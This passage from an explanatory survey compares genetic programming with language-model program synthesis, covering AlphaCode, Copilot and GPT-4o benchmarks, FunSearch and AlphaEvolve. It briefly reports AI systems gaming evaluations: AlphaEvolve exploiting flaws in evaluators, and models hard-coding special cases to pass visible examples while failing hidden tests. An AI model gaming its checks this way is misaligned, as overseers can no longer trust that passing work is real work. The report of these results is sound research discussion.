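DeepMind's AlphaCode took sampling much further. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained models on 715 gigabytes of code in 12 languages, then on solutions to competition problems. For each new problem, the system worked as follows:

1. It generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++, and varied the prompts to make them more diverse.
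2. It ran them on the examples in the problem description, which eliminated over 99% of them.
3. It ran the rest on extra inputs from a second model and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. Correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many ways, so large groups were more likely to be correct.
4. It submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total.

AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the problems in the validation set. In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, it ranked in the top 54% of participants on average, close to the median.

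AlphaCode sampled programs from a trained model and filtered them. It didn't feed test results back to the model or derive new programs from earlier ones, so its results can't come from evolution. Sampling alone also had diminishing returns. With the largest model, going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems solved from 21.0% to 26.2%, but going from 100,000 to a million raised it only from 31.8% to 34.2%.

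Li and colleagues tested how much the general training contributed by varying it across four versions of a smaller model. They then trained all four on competition problems in the same way, except that the Python-only version used only Python solutions.

| Earlier training | Solved with 1,000 samples | Solved with 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Python code | 5.8% | 15.5% |
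| General text, including some code | 9.7% | 21.2% |
| Code in 12 languages | 12.4% | 21.5% |

The model with earlier training on code in 12 languages solved more problems with 1,000 samples than the model without it solved with 100,000. The better prior from that training helped more on these problems than drawing 100 times as many samples.

A model might get such results by copying, so Li and colleagues looked for long stretches of text that AlphaCode's solutions shared with the training data. Human solutions shared such stretches about as often, and the shared text was mostly routine code for reading the input. They also inspected 50 solutions and found no copied core logic. AlphaCode's programs avoided bloat too, containing about as much useless code as human ones.

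Passing the examples was much easier than solving the problem. With a million samples, the largest model found a program that passed the examples for 92% of the problems, but with ten submissions per problem it solved only about a third. The examples are ambiguous, as they are for FlashFill, so a program can pass them and still be wrong.

A prior can also mislead. Codex wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt asked for correct code, because buggy code tends to appear alongside more buggy code. This drop in quality was greater in larger models. Since probabilities add up to 1, a model that favours human-like programs must also make other programs less likely. If the best solution looks unlike anything people write, a trained model could take longer to find it than a random generator.

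### Language models as mutation operators

Language models can also change existing programs, in place of GP's random mutations. Lehman, Jain and colleagues did this in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) with a "diff model", trained on changes that programmers saved on GitHub and the short messages explaining them. The model learns to predict how a person would change a given file to match a given message.

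Lehman and colleagues compared a diff model of 300 million weights with GP mutation at fixing bugs in a Python function for four-bit parity. The correct function adds the bits b1, b2, b3 and b4 and takes the remainder after dividing by 2. The first four bugs replaced these names with c1, c2, c3 and c4, one at a time, and the fifth changed the 2 to a 3. Each method had to fix all the bugs in a single mutation. The diff model received the message "Fixed bugs."

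The success rate of GP mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, as one would expect from independent random changes, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. If each correct repair had a 1 in 20 chance (an invented figure), fixing all five would take about 3.2 million attempts. The diff model did about as well with four bugs as with one. Those four bugs were the same naming mistake repeated, and programmers usually correct such mistakes all at once. Adding the fifth bug, which was of a different kind, lowered the diff model's success rate, but the model still sometimes fixed all five.

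In a second test, Lehman and colleagues changed one or both plus signs in a quadratic formula to minus signs. Changing both signs instead of one greatly reduced GP's success rate but didn't affect the diff model's.

GP normally makes up for weak mutations by repeating them over many generations, which this experiment didn't allow. But repetition works only if partial repairs improve the score, and on parity they usually don't. A model that makes several related changes at once doesn't need each one to improve the score, so it can find repairs that selection often misses.

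The comparison has limits, some of which Lehman and colleagues acknowledge. Their GP mutation changed single nodes in a tree, and they note that more sophisticated operators exist, though they did adjust the mutation rate by hand and choose a type of mutation that suited these bugs. The diff model also had more information, because it received an English description of what the function should do, which GP could not use, and a message indicating that there were bugs to fix. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can make coordinated changes, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the description.

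### Do better mutations make software faster?

Genetic improvement is a branch of GP that starts from working software and searches for changes that improve it, for example by making it faster. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023), Brownlee, Callan and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 as a source of edits to JCodec, a Java video library. They drew 1,000 random edits of each type and counted how many passed JCodec's tests. They then ran a local search that started from the working code and kept an edit only if the program passed the tests and ran faster.

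| Type of edit | Random edits that passed | Different edits among these | Speed-ups found by local search | Best speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, delete, replace or swap statements | 91 | 80 | 71 | 508 ms |
| Insert a break, continue or return | 166 | 161 | 136 | 313 ms |
| GPT-3.5, medium prompt | 292 | 154 | 164 | 395 ms |
| GPT-3.5, detailed prompt | 230 | 110 | 196 | 316 ms |

GPT-3.5's edits passed the tests more often than standard edits did and produced more speed-ups, but a standard edit produced the largest speed-up. The model also repeated some of its edits. With duplicates removed, its best prompt produced slightly fewer passing edits than random insertion did. With a minimal prompt, none of the 1,000 edits was usable, largely because the toolkit couldn't parse the model's answers.

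The result for the best speed-up didn't hold up in a larger study of five Java projects. *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's edit produced the biggest speed-up on every project, including JCodec. GPT-3.5's edits passed the tests 77% of the time on average, compared with 12% for standard statement edits. Edits from the two smaller models, Mistral and TinyDolphin, passed 31% and 7% of the time, so a weak model can be worse than random editing.

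A high pass rate can be misleading, because an edit that does nothing also passes the tests. Brownlee and colleagues found that some of the model's answers repeated the original code or changed only its comments. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025) describes PatchCat, a tool that sorts model edits into 18 types and predicts which edits will have no effect, so a search can skip them.

Model edits also take longer to produce. On one project, the search could generate and test only 127 GPT-3.5 edits in the time it needed for 1,000 standard ones. On another project, the tests were so slow that using GPT-3.5 added only 5% to the total time.

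### Which parts of the prior matter?

Valid syntax is probably the least important advantage over GP, since most GP systems already guarantee it. It mainly lets the search use ordinary languages such as Python. Real software also has rules that a simple grammar doesn't capture, such as using only variables that exist. In the 2025 study, fewer than half of the standard edits with valid syntax compiled on average, while 835 of GPT-3.5's 836 syntactically valid edits on one project did.

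Idioms probably matter more. A loop that adds up a list needs a starting total, a step that updates it and a way to stop. GP has to assemble these parts separately, and the score often doesn't improve until they all work together. A language model has been trained on many examples of the complete pattern and can write it in one go. The benefit of earlier training in AlphaCode fits this explanation, though that experiment didn't separate idioms from everything else in the code.

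Knowing existing libraries shortens the program that the search has to find. A user of GP normally has to choose the available functions and constants in advance, as Helmuth and Spector did when they supplied the table of Scrabble letter values. A language model can call any library function it has seen often enough, or write out a well-known table itself. It can also call functions that don't exist, as Codex sometimes did, a mistake GP can't make. None of these experiments separately measured how much library knowledge contributed.

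The effect of a specification in words is easier to measure. Li and colleagues rewrote some of AlphaCode's problem descriptions and counted correct samples from a smaller model. The share of correct samples was 17.1% with the original descriptions, 19.4% with wordier versions, and only 0.03% with versions that left out necessary details. In a separate test on other problems, simplifying the description raised the share from 3.0% to 15.7%. The description therefore did much to narrow the search. The model may not need much ordinary text to learn to use such descriptions. Chen and colleagues found that Codex learned faster when it started from GPT-3 instead of an untrained network, but its final performance was no better, perhaps because the code dataset was so large.

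Language models can also use error messages. If a program that averages a list crashes on an empty one, a GP system only records another failed test. The error message gives the line number and the cause, division by zero, and a language model can use that text in its next attempt. The experiments described here with DeepCoder, Codex and AlphaCode didn't use error messages, and neither did the mutation studies. Brownlee and colleagues doubted that error messages would help much with edits that failed to compile, because such failures often indicate deeper problems. But they had tested only GPT-3.5 and two small models, and they left the question to future work.

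## How do genetic programming and language models compare on the same problems?

A language model that gets an English description of the task solves slightly more of GP's standard benchmark problems than GP does, and solves them far more reliably. Most of that lead disappears when the model gets only examples, as GP does, at least for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models do better from examples alone, but the tests that show this use other problems and don't include GP.

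### GitHub Copilot and GP on 54 problems

In *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis*, Sobania, Petke and colleagues (2024) tested GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex, on all 54 problems in PSB1 and PSB2. In June 2023, they put each problem's description into a code editor as a comment above an empty Python function and collected 100 suggestions for completing it. A suggestion counted as correct if it passed every test, usually 1,000 of them. They took the GP results from earlier papers.

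| | Copilot | PushGP |
|---|---|---|
| PSB1 problems solved (of 29) | 26 | 25 |
| PSB2 problems solved (of 25) | 20 | 17 |
| Average success rate on PSB1 | 61% | 42% |
| Average success rate on PSB2 | 51% | 19% |

The PushGP figures are for down-sampled lexicase selection. Three problems have no published PushGP result, and the averages include them as failures. Grammar-guided GP solved 17 of the PSB1 problems.

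Copilot and PushGP solved similar numbers of problems, 46 and 42, but their success rates differed much more. Copilot's first suggestion was correct on 31 problems. It also solved some problems that GP had failed to solve, with 73 correct suggestions out of 100 for Collatz Numbers, 75 for Shopping List and 79 for Vector Distance. Wallis Pi and Word Stats remained unsolved.

Sobania and colleagues report that Copilot did significantly better than GP on 28 problems and significantly worse on three. This exaggerates Copilot's lead, because a method apparently counted as significantly better only if it beat every other method, including the other version of PushGP. On the Digits problem, the two versions of PushGP succeeded in 19 and 28 runs and Copilot in none, but this doesn't count as a win for GP. If we compare only success rates, Copilot beat down-sampled PushGP on 36 problems and lost on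 14. PushGP's largest lead was on X-Word Lines, where it succeeded 91 times and Copilot once.

Some of Copilot's failures came from vague problem descriptions. In the Solve Boolean problem, the program must evaluate a logical expression such as T|F, and none of Copilot's 100 suggestions was correct. When Sobania and colleagues added an explanation of the symbols, Copilot produced a correct program.

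### Code size and variety

Sobania and colleagues also compared Copilot's code with Python programs from a grammar-guided GP system on eight problems. The GP programs were usually longer. For Fizz Buzz, their median length was about 30 lines, compared with about nine for Copilot's.

Copilot and GP both produced programs that pass all the tests for the Scrabble Score problem, but the programs differ in style. Copilot's program lists the letters worth one point, then those worth two, and so on, and adds up the total. GP's program looks up each letter in a table of scores that the user supplied, but adds pointless calculations, such as taking the maximum of a variable and itself or applying a function to every item in an empty list.

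GP's programs were also more varied. With variable and function names ignored, 96% of them had a unique structure, compared with 28% of Copilot's. The 100 GP programs for Fizz Buzz were all different, while Copilot produced 13 different ones. Sobania and colleagues take this as a sign that GP can find new ways to solve a problem.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The counts include incorrect programs. On GCD, which asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, GP produced 87 different programs, and none of them worked. Two programs that use the same method also count as different if they are bloated in different ways. A better test would simplify the correct programs and compare only those.

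Some of Copilot's correct programs were slow or unsafe. Most of its correct solutions to GCD took over ten seconds to run through the tests, and some took over 30. Its solution to Solve Boolean used Python's eval function, which executes whatever text it receives, so a malicious input could run harmful code. A GP user can prevent this by leaving eval out of the grammar.

### How much does the description help?

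Copilot had an English description of each problem, whereas GP had only examples. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the description from that of the model. They ran PushGP 100 times on each PSB2 problem and queried GPT-4o 100 times with each of three prompts, which contained the examples, the description or both. Each query, like each GP run, produced one program. To succeed, a program had to pass all the training examples and 2,000 further tests.

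| | PushGP, examples | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with 200 examples | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |
| Problems solved with 50 examples | 14 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Average success rate (200 examples) | 18% | 23% | 44% | 54% |
| Middle Character | 75% | 9% | 100% | 99% |
| Fuel Cost | 56% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| GCD | 14% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin Sums | 17% | 0% | 0% | 76% |
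| Twitter | 56% | 11% | 0% | 11% |

Given only examples, GPT-4o solved two fewer problems than PushGP, but its average success rate was about 5 percentage points higher. When it was also given the English description, its lead in average success rate grew to 36 points. So on these problems, most of the model's advantage in reliability came from the description. GP can't read a description, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a similar hint would have helped it.

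In the Middle Character problem, for example, the program must return the middle character of a string, or the middle two if the length is even. One sentence fully describes the task, and GPT-4o almost always solved it from that sentence. Given 200 examples instead, GPT-4o succeeded in only 9 of 100 queries, while PushGP succeeded in 75 runs.

GPT-4o solved fewer problems from the description alone than from examples alone, but it solved them far more reliably. On Coin Sums, it always failed with either one alone but succeeded 76% of the time with both. Examples can settle details that a description of the general rule leaves open.

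PushGP was more sensitive to the number of examples, solving three fewer problems with 50 examples than with 200. This matters in practice because a user without a working program may have to write each example by hand, whereas the benchmarks generate theirs automatically.

### Can GP solve anything that the models can't?

PushGP solved five problems that GPT-4o did not solve with any prompt. Together, the two systems solved 23 of the 25 problems when GPT-4o was given both kinds of information, and 22 when it was given only examples. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that using both systems gives the best chance of success.

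However, Copilot had already solved three of those five problems in the earlier study, including Indices of Substring with 82 correct suggestions out of 100. That leaves only Bouncing Balls and Dice Game, where PushGP succeeded in 3% of runs.

GPT-4o's results also look suspiciously low on some problems. Given only the description, it never solved Indices of Substring, Leaders, Shopping List, Twitter or Vector Distance. Copilot, which used an older model, had success rates of 67% to 89% on all five. The prompt's wording or the way the system checked the outputs may explain some of these failures. The two studies used different prompts. For instance, Hernandez and colleagues told GPT-4o not to import any packages.

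The case for GP is stronger when only examples are available, as Helmuth and Spector suggested in SIGEVolution. PushGP clearly beat GPT-4o on Middle Character, Fuel Cost and Twitter. But GPT-4o did much better on GCD and Fizz Buzz, familiar exercises that a model might recognise from a few examples.

### Training data and computing power

Any comparison that uses published exercises has to allow for the possibility that the language model was trained on their solutions, because people post them online. Sobania and colleagues warn that Copilot may have seen many of the problems during training. They cite a study by Tian and colleagues in which a language model did notably worse on programming problems published after its training than on older ones.

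To test this informally, Sobania and colleagues changed Vector Average so that the program had to round the average differently, multiply it by 5 and return whether the result was greater than 10. Copilot still wrote a correct program. This suggests that it can adapt a known solution, but one modified problem isn't enough to tell how much of its overall score came from memory.

GP gets outside help too, such as the table of letter values in Scrabble Score. But a person chooses that help, whereas nobody knows exactly what help a model got from its training data.

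The other fairness issue is computing power. Hernandez and colleagues propose three conditions for a fair comparison: the same information, one attempt per run and equal computing resources, including those used to train the model. Their experiment with examples alone meets the first two, but they didn't attempt to equalize computing resources.

By a rough calculation, the money spent training GPT-3, the model that Codex started from, would pay for about 200,000 PushGP runs on each of the 54 problems instead of 100. Hernandez and colleagues cite an estimate that the training cost $4.3 million. A full PushGP run takes about eight hours at the speed reported for the first PSB2 runs, so at an assumed price of 5 cents per hour of computing, $4.3 million would buy about 11 million runs. With 200,000 runs per problem, PushGP would probably find solutions that turn up in one run in 100,000.

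Equal spending could therefore narrow the gap in the number of problems solved, but it wouldn't change the success rate per run. It would also assign the model's whole training cost to 54 exercises. Once trained, the model can produce a program in seconds, while GP takes hours or days.

### Newer models with only examples

Programming from examples has improved since GPT-4o. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on working out 1,114 hidden Python functions. The functions averaged about ten lines, and the longest had 74. For each function, a model started with ten examples and could request the outputs for inputs it chose, up to 30 examples in total. It could also submit two programs for checking, and if one failed, it received an input that the program got wrong.

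GPT-4o solved 28.7% of the functions. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 52.7%. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. These figures are for a version of the test that hid the functions' names. When Wei and colleagues revealed the names, which briefly describe the functions (is_palindrome, for example), GPT-4o's score rose to 37.8% and o3-mini's to 59.5%.

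The functions in CodeARC come from published collections, so the models may have been trained on some of them. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating problems at random. Each solution is a sequence of find-and-replace rules whose order matters. Starting from "cab", replacing a with b and then b with c gives "ccc", but the opposite order gives "cbc". The model is given only the strings before and after the whole sequence, and has to find rules that turn one into the other.

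On the easier problems, with two to five rules and five examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 18.5% and GPT-5, a 2025 reasoning model, solved 72.4%. When Naik and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct rules in the wrong order, it found a working order 99.7% of the time, so most of the difficulty was in finding the rules. The harder problems had longer sequences and 50 examples, and on the longest of these, success rates stayed below 5% even with much more computation.

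The scoring is lenient in that a solution only has to reproduce the given examples, with no hidden tests. But training on human code helps much less with random rules, since nobody writes programs like these. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models can search for an unfamiliar rule than of how well they can reconstruct ordinary software.

*Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on basic, algorithmic, geometric and image-based tasks, again giving them only examples. A classic method of the kind behind FlashFill solved 15% of the tasks. Three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved about 31% to 36% when they answered directly. (Dong and colleagues report 44% for Claude, but that average leaves out the image-based tasks, which were the hardest.) Evolutionary loops in which a language model repeatedly revised its programs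 solved 45% to 59%.

Passing the examples did not guarantee success here either. In one task, the program should return a number's prime factors, and the examples are pairs such as 12 and [2, 2, 3]. A model can pass every example by writing a long list of special cases, but that program fails on any new number. Of 42 runs that failed the hidden tests, 36 produced programs that passed every visible example. The programs from failed runs averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for successful runs.

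These benchmarks show large gains between models but don't compare any model with GP. GPT-4o roughly matched PushGP on PSB2, and o3-mini solved nearly twice as many CodeARC functions as GPT-4o, so newer models would probably beat PushGP when given only examples. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so current systems would probably score higher.

### Asking for better examples

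A system can also learn more from the same number of examples by choosing them well. Suppose the only example is that the input 2 gives 4. The function could be x², 2x or x + 2. Asking about the input 3 would separate all three, because the answers would be 9, 6 and 5. Asking about 0 would separate only x + 2 from the others.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, turn this into a general method:

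1. A language model generates many candidate programs. The system groups those that give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs.
2. It estimates each group's probability from the probabilities that the model gives to the programs.
3. It picks the input whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, and asks the user for the correct output.
4. It discards the programs that give a different output, and generates new ones if too few remain.
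5. It stops when one group has more than half of the total probability, and returns a program from that group.

The method needs fewer questions when the prior gives the correct group a higher probability. Chan and Cotterell prove that if the correct group starts with probability p and every answer is guaranteed to provide at least one bit of information, the exact version of the method needs at most about log₂(1/p) questions, or about ten when p = 1/1,024. The method can still return the wrong program if an incorrect group started with a higher probability and fits all the answers.

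They tested it on CodeARC with six small open models, starting each with ten examples. The method raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-32B from 29.9% to 41.5% and that of Olmo3-7B from 11.3% to 33.2%, but made Ministral-8B slightly worse. Overconfidence was a common problem. The group to which a model assigned the highest probability was correct much less often than that probability implied, so the system often stopped querying too early.

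## How do evolutionary loops built on language models work?

An evolutionary loop built on a language model keeps the population and the scoring of genetic programming but has a language model write the new programs. The two best-known systems are FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind. Each prompt contains programs that have already scored well, so later candidates can build on earlier ones, whereas AlphaCode drew its million samples independently.

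### The loop, step by step

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

1. The user writes a seed program, which has to run but can do its job badly. Special comments mark the parts that the system may change, and the rest of the code stays fixed.
2. The user writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
3. The system picks a parent from its database of scored programs, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
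4. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions, and any background the user wants to add, such as equations or a research paper.
5. The language model replies with an edit, which quotes the lines to replace and gives the new ones. If the program is short, the model can rewrite all of it.
6. The system applies the edit and tests the child, starting with the cheapest tests. A child that fails an early test never reaches the expensive ones.
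7. The system stores the child and its scores in the database and goes back to step 3.

Running the quick tests first saves time because some evaluations are very slow. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate. Suppose a full test takes 100 minutes, and a one-minute check beforehand rejects 90% of candidates. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes 11,000 minutes instead of 100,000.

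### One candidate in circle packing

In one of AlphaEvolve's test problems, a program must place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1. The circles may have different sizes but can't overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve raised the best known score from 2.634 to 2.635. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, later did slightly better. Here is how a candidate might pass through such a loop, with programs simple enough to check by hand:

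1. The parent divides the square into a 6 × 6 grid and puts a circle of radius 1/12 in 26 of the 36 cells. Its score is 26/12, or about 2.167.
2. The prompt shows the parent's code and score, adds a few other programs, and asks for an improvement.
3. The model proposes a 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1, plus a 26th circle of radius 0.05 in the gap between four of them.
4. The evaluator checks the distances. The centre of the small circle is about 0.1414 from the centres of its neighbours, but the radii add up to 0.15. The circles overlap, so the candidate is invalid.
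5. In another attempt, the model gives the small circle a radius of 0.0414. Now everything fits, and the score is 25 × 0.1 + 0.0414 = 2.5414.
6. The new program enters the database and can become a parent.

Getting from 2.541 to 2.635 requires programs that adjust the arrangement themselves. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes the one its system found. It starts with circles in a spiral, with some at the corners and edges. It then refines the arrangement with gradients and uses random moves to escape arrangements that small adjustments can't improve.

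ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's score after testing fewer than 150 programs. Each of the later programs searches through many arrangements itself, so the program count leaves out much of the searching.

### Keeping the population varied

A loop that always picks the best program as the parent tends to get stuck. When Lange and colleagues tried this on circle packing, the scores rose quickly and then levelled off.

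ShinkaEvolve picks parent programs at random, in proportion to a weight that is the product of two numbers. The first rises from 0 to 1 with the program's score and is 0.5 at the median score. The second is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of children the program already has. A top program with a first number of 0.9 and eight children gets a weight of 0.9/9 = 0.1. A median program with no children gets 0.5, so ShinkaEvolve is five times as likely to pick it.

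ShinkaEvolve also rejects some candidates before testing them. It compares the new code with existing programs and, if the new code looks too similar to one of them, uses a language model to judge whether the difference is meaningful.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which evolves programs in separate groups called islands. Every four hours, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs whose scores match on every input. It then picks a group, favouring high scores, and a program from that group, favouring short ones. Using separate scores for each input makes this similar to lexicase selection, and the preference for short programs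 works against bloat.

AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best one in each. If the categories depend on length, for example, a long program competes only with other long programs.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of n-digit lists, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two digits, the largest cap set has four members, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding 22 would break the rule, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six digits.

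When FunSearch looks for cap sets, the model writes only the function that gives each list a priority. A fixed piece of code then goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless doing so would break the rule. The prompt shows the model two earlier versions of the function, with the better one second, followed by the first line of a third version for it to complete.

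The seed function gives every list the same priority. If the code then goes through the lists in numerical order, it keeps exactly those that contain only 0s and 1s. For eight digits, that is 2⁸ = 256 lists. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), and FunSearch found a cap set with 512 members.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their results needed on the order of a million samples from Codey, a fairly small code model. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) puts the number at about 2.5 million. Only four of 140 runs found the set of 512.

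Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as digits are added. The long-run growth factor per digit is at most 2.756, and the best lower bound before FunSearch was 2.2180. FunSearch raised this to 2.2184 by building a related kind of set. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated certain groups of digits alike. They then searched only sets with that symmetry, a much smaller space, and the bound rose to 2.2202. A FunSearch researcher quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says this change "quickly" led to much larger sets. *X-evolve* (2025) later raised the bound to 2.2203.

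FunSearch also improved a practical rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The standard "best fit" rule uses the fullest bin that still has room. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 38 units free and another has 80. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 8, which may never be filled. FunSearch's rules tend to use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise use one with more room. On one set of problems with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule exceeded that minimum by 0.03%.

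Mathematicians who used FunSearch on their own problems had more modest results. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) reports that programs evolved for one size of problem tended not to work well on other sizes, and that more expensive models brought no consistent benefit. The cap set problem is also no longer a reliable test, because newer models may have been trained on the record-breaking program, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which describes a reimplementation of FunSearch, warns.

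### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve can change much more code than FunSearch, and it uses stronger models. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
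| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Strong general models, with better results from better models |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, background and test results |
| Scores | One | Several |

The first version of AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models. The faster one supplied most of the ideas, and the stronger one occasionally suggested better ones. Scoring programs on several metrics often helped even when the user cared about only one, perhaps because programs that do well on different metrics give the models more varied examples.

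The table doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the two systems mostly worked on different problems.

### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers.

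AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by improving a seed program that used gradient descent to search for multiplication methods. Over 15 edits, it changed the optimiser and the starting values, added random noise, and introduced a penalty that pushed the numbers in the solution towards whole and half values. The evaluator then rounded these numbers to make the final method exact. Gradient descent had rarely worked well for finding programs, but here it did the numerical work inside a program that a language model had edited.

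Saving one multiplication matters more for larger matrices, because the method can be applied repeatedly to blocks. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, six rounds would take 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12% fewer. The method doesn't help with real-number matrices of any realistic size, because each complex multiplication requires at least three real ones.

Novikov and colleagues note that people knew of methods with fewer than 49 multiplications before this record, but those methods can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. An earlier DeepMind system had found a method with 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1.

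AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on 14 of 54 matrix sizes, matched it on 38 and fell short on two. Other researchers independently matched one of the improvements at about the same time.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 67 problems, some with known solutions. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved several.

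"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" (2025) mostly uses AlphaEvolve in "search mode", where the evolved programs themselves search for solutions. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Calling a language model is slow, but one call can produce a program that tries millions of solutions without further calls. The best programs tend to make large changes early in a run and small adjustments later.

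Several of the early records have since improved:

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.5032 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.961 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | |

The goal in the autocorrelation problems is to find a function that, when combined with shifted copies of itself, gives a result with a low peak (the first problem) or a flat top (the second). On the second problem, two other researchers used gradient-based methods to reach 0.9016, which beat AlphaEvolve's first result. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it also began to use gradients and eventually reached 0.961.

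In generalizer mode, a program has to solve a problem for every size, and its score is an average over many sizes. This mode produced a new, slightly better construction for the three-dimensional version of a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

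AlphaEvolve often needed human help. On a problem about sets of whole numbers, it couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better) until the researchers gave it code for a known construction. It then reached 2.6390. On another problem, it found much better solutions once they told it what size of solution was possible, but not how to achieve it. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

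Stronger models were not always worth the extra cost. On the first autocorrelation problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost 15 to 30 times less per token. Beating the earlier record cost as little as a few dollars in model calls. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They also saw it exploit flaws in their evaluators.

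### From data centres to paying customers

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of processor capacity can't take more jobs, even if it has plenty of memory left. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives each machine the score

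−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the machine with the highest score. If a job would use half of each resource on one machine, that machine scores −3. If it would use 90% of the free processor capacity but only 10% of the free memory on another, that machine scores about −10.1. The rule therefore avoids assignments that would leave a lot of memory with almost no processor capacity to go with it.

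AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator that used records of past workloads. Engineers then checked the best rule on newer data before using it throughout Google's data centres. According to Google, the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's total computing capacity on average. Google chose it over a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it.

AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini models, and Google also reports that it made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

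By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPU chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also reduced the extra data written by the company's Spanner database by 20%. In two days, it found better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months.

AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, collect results from early users. The payments company Klarna says it doubled the speed of one of its largest training systems after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. FM Logistic reports warehouse routes that are 10.4% more efficient.

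All of these figures come from Google or its customers, and neither publication reports how many attempts failed. Researchers at Old Dominion University say that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a model of ageing from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature", but AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, whose training data may well have included descriptions of that model.

### Open systems and models that learn during the search

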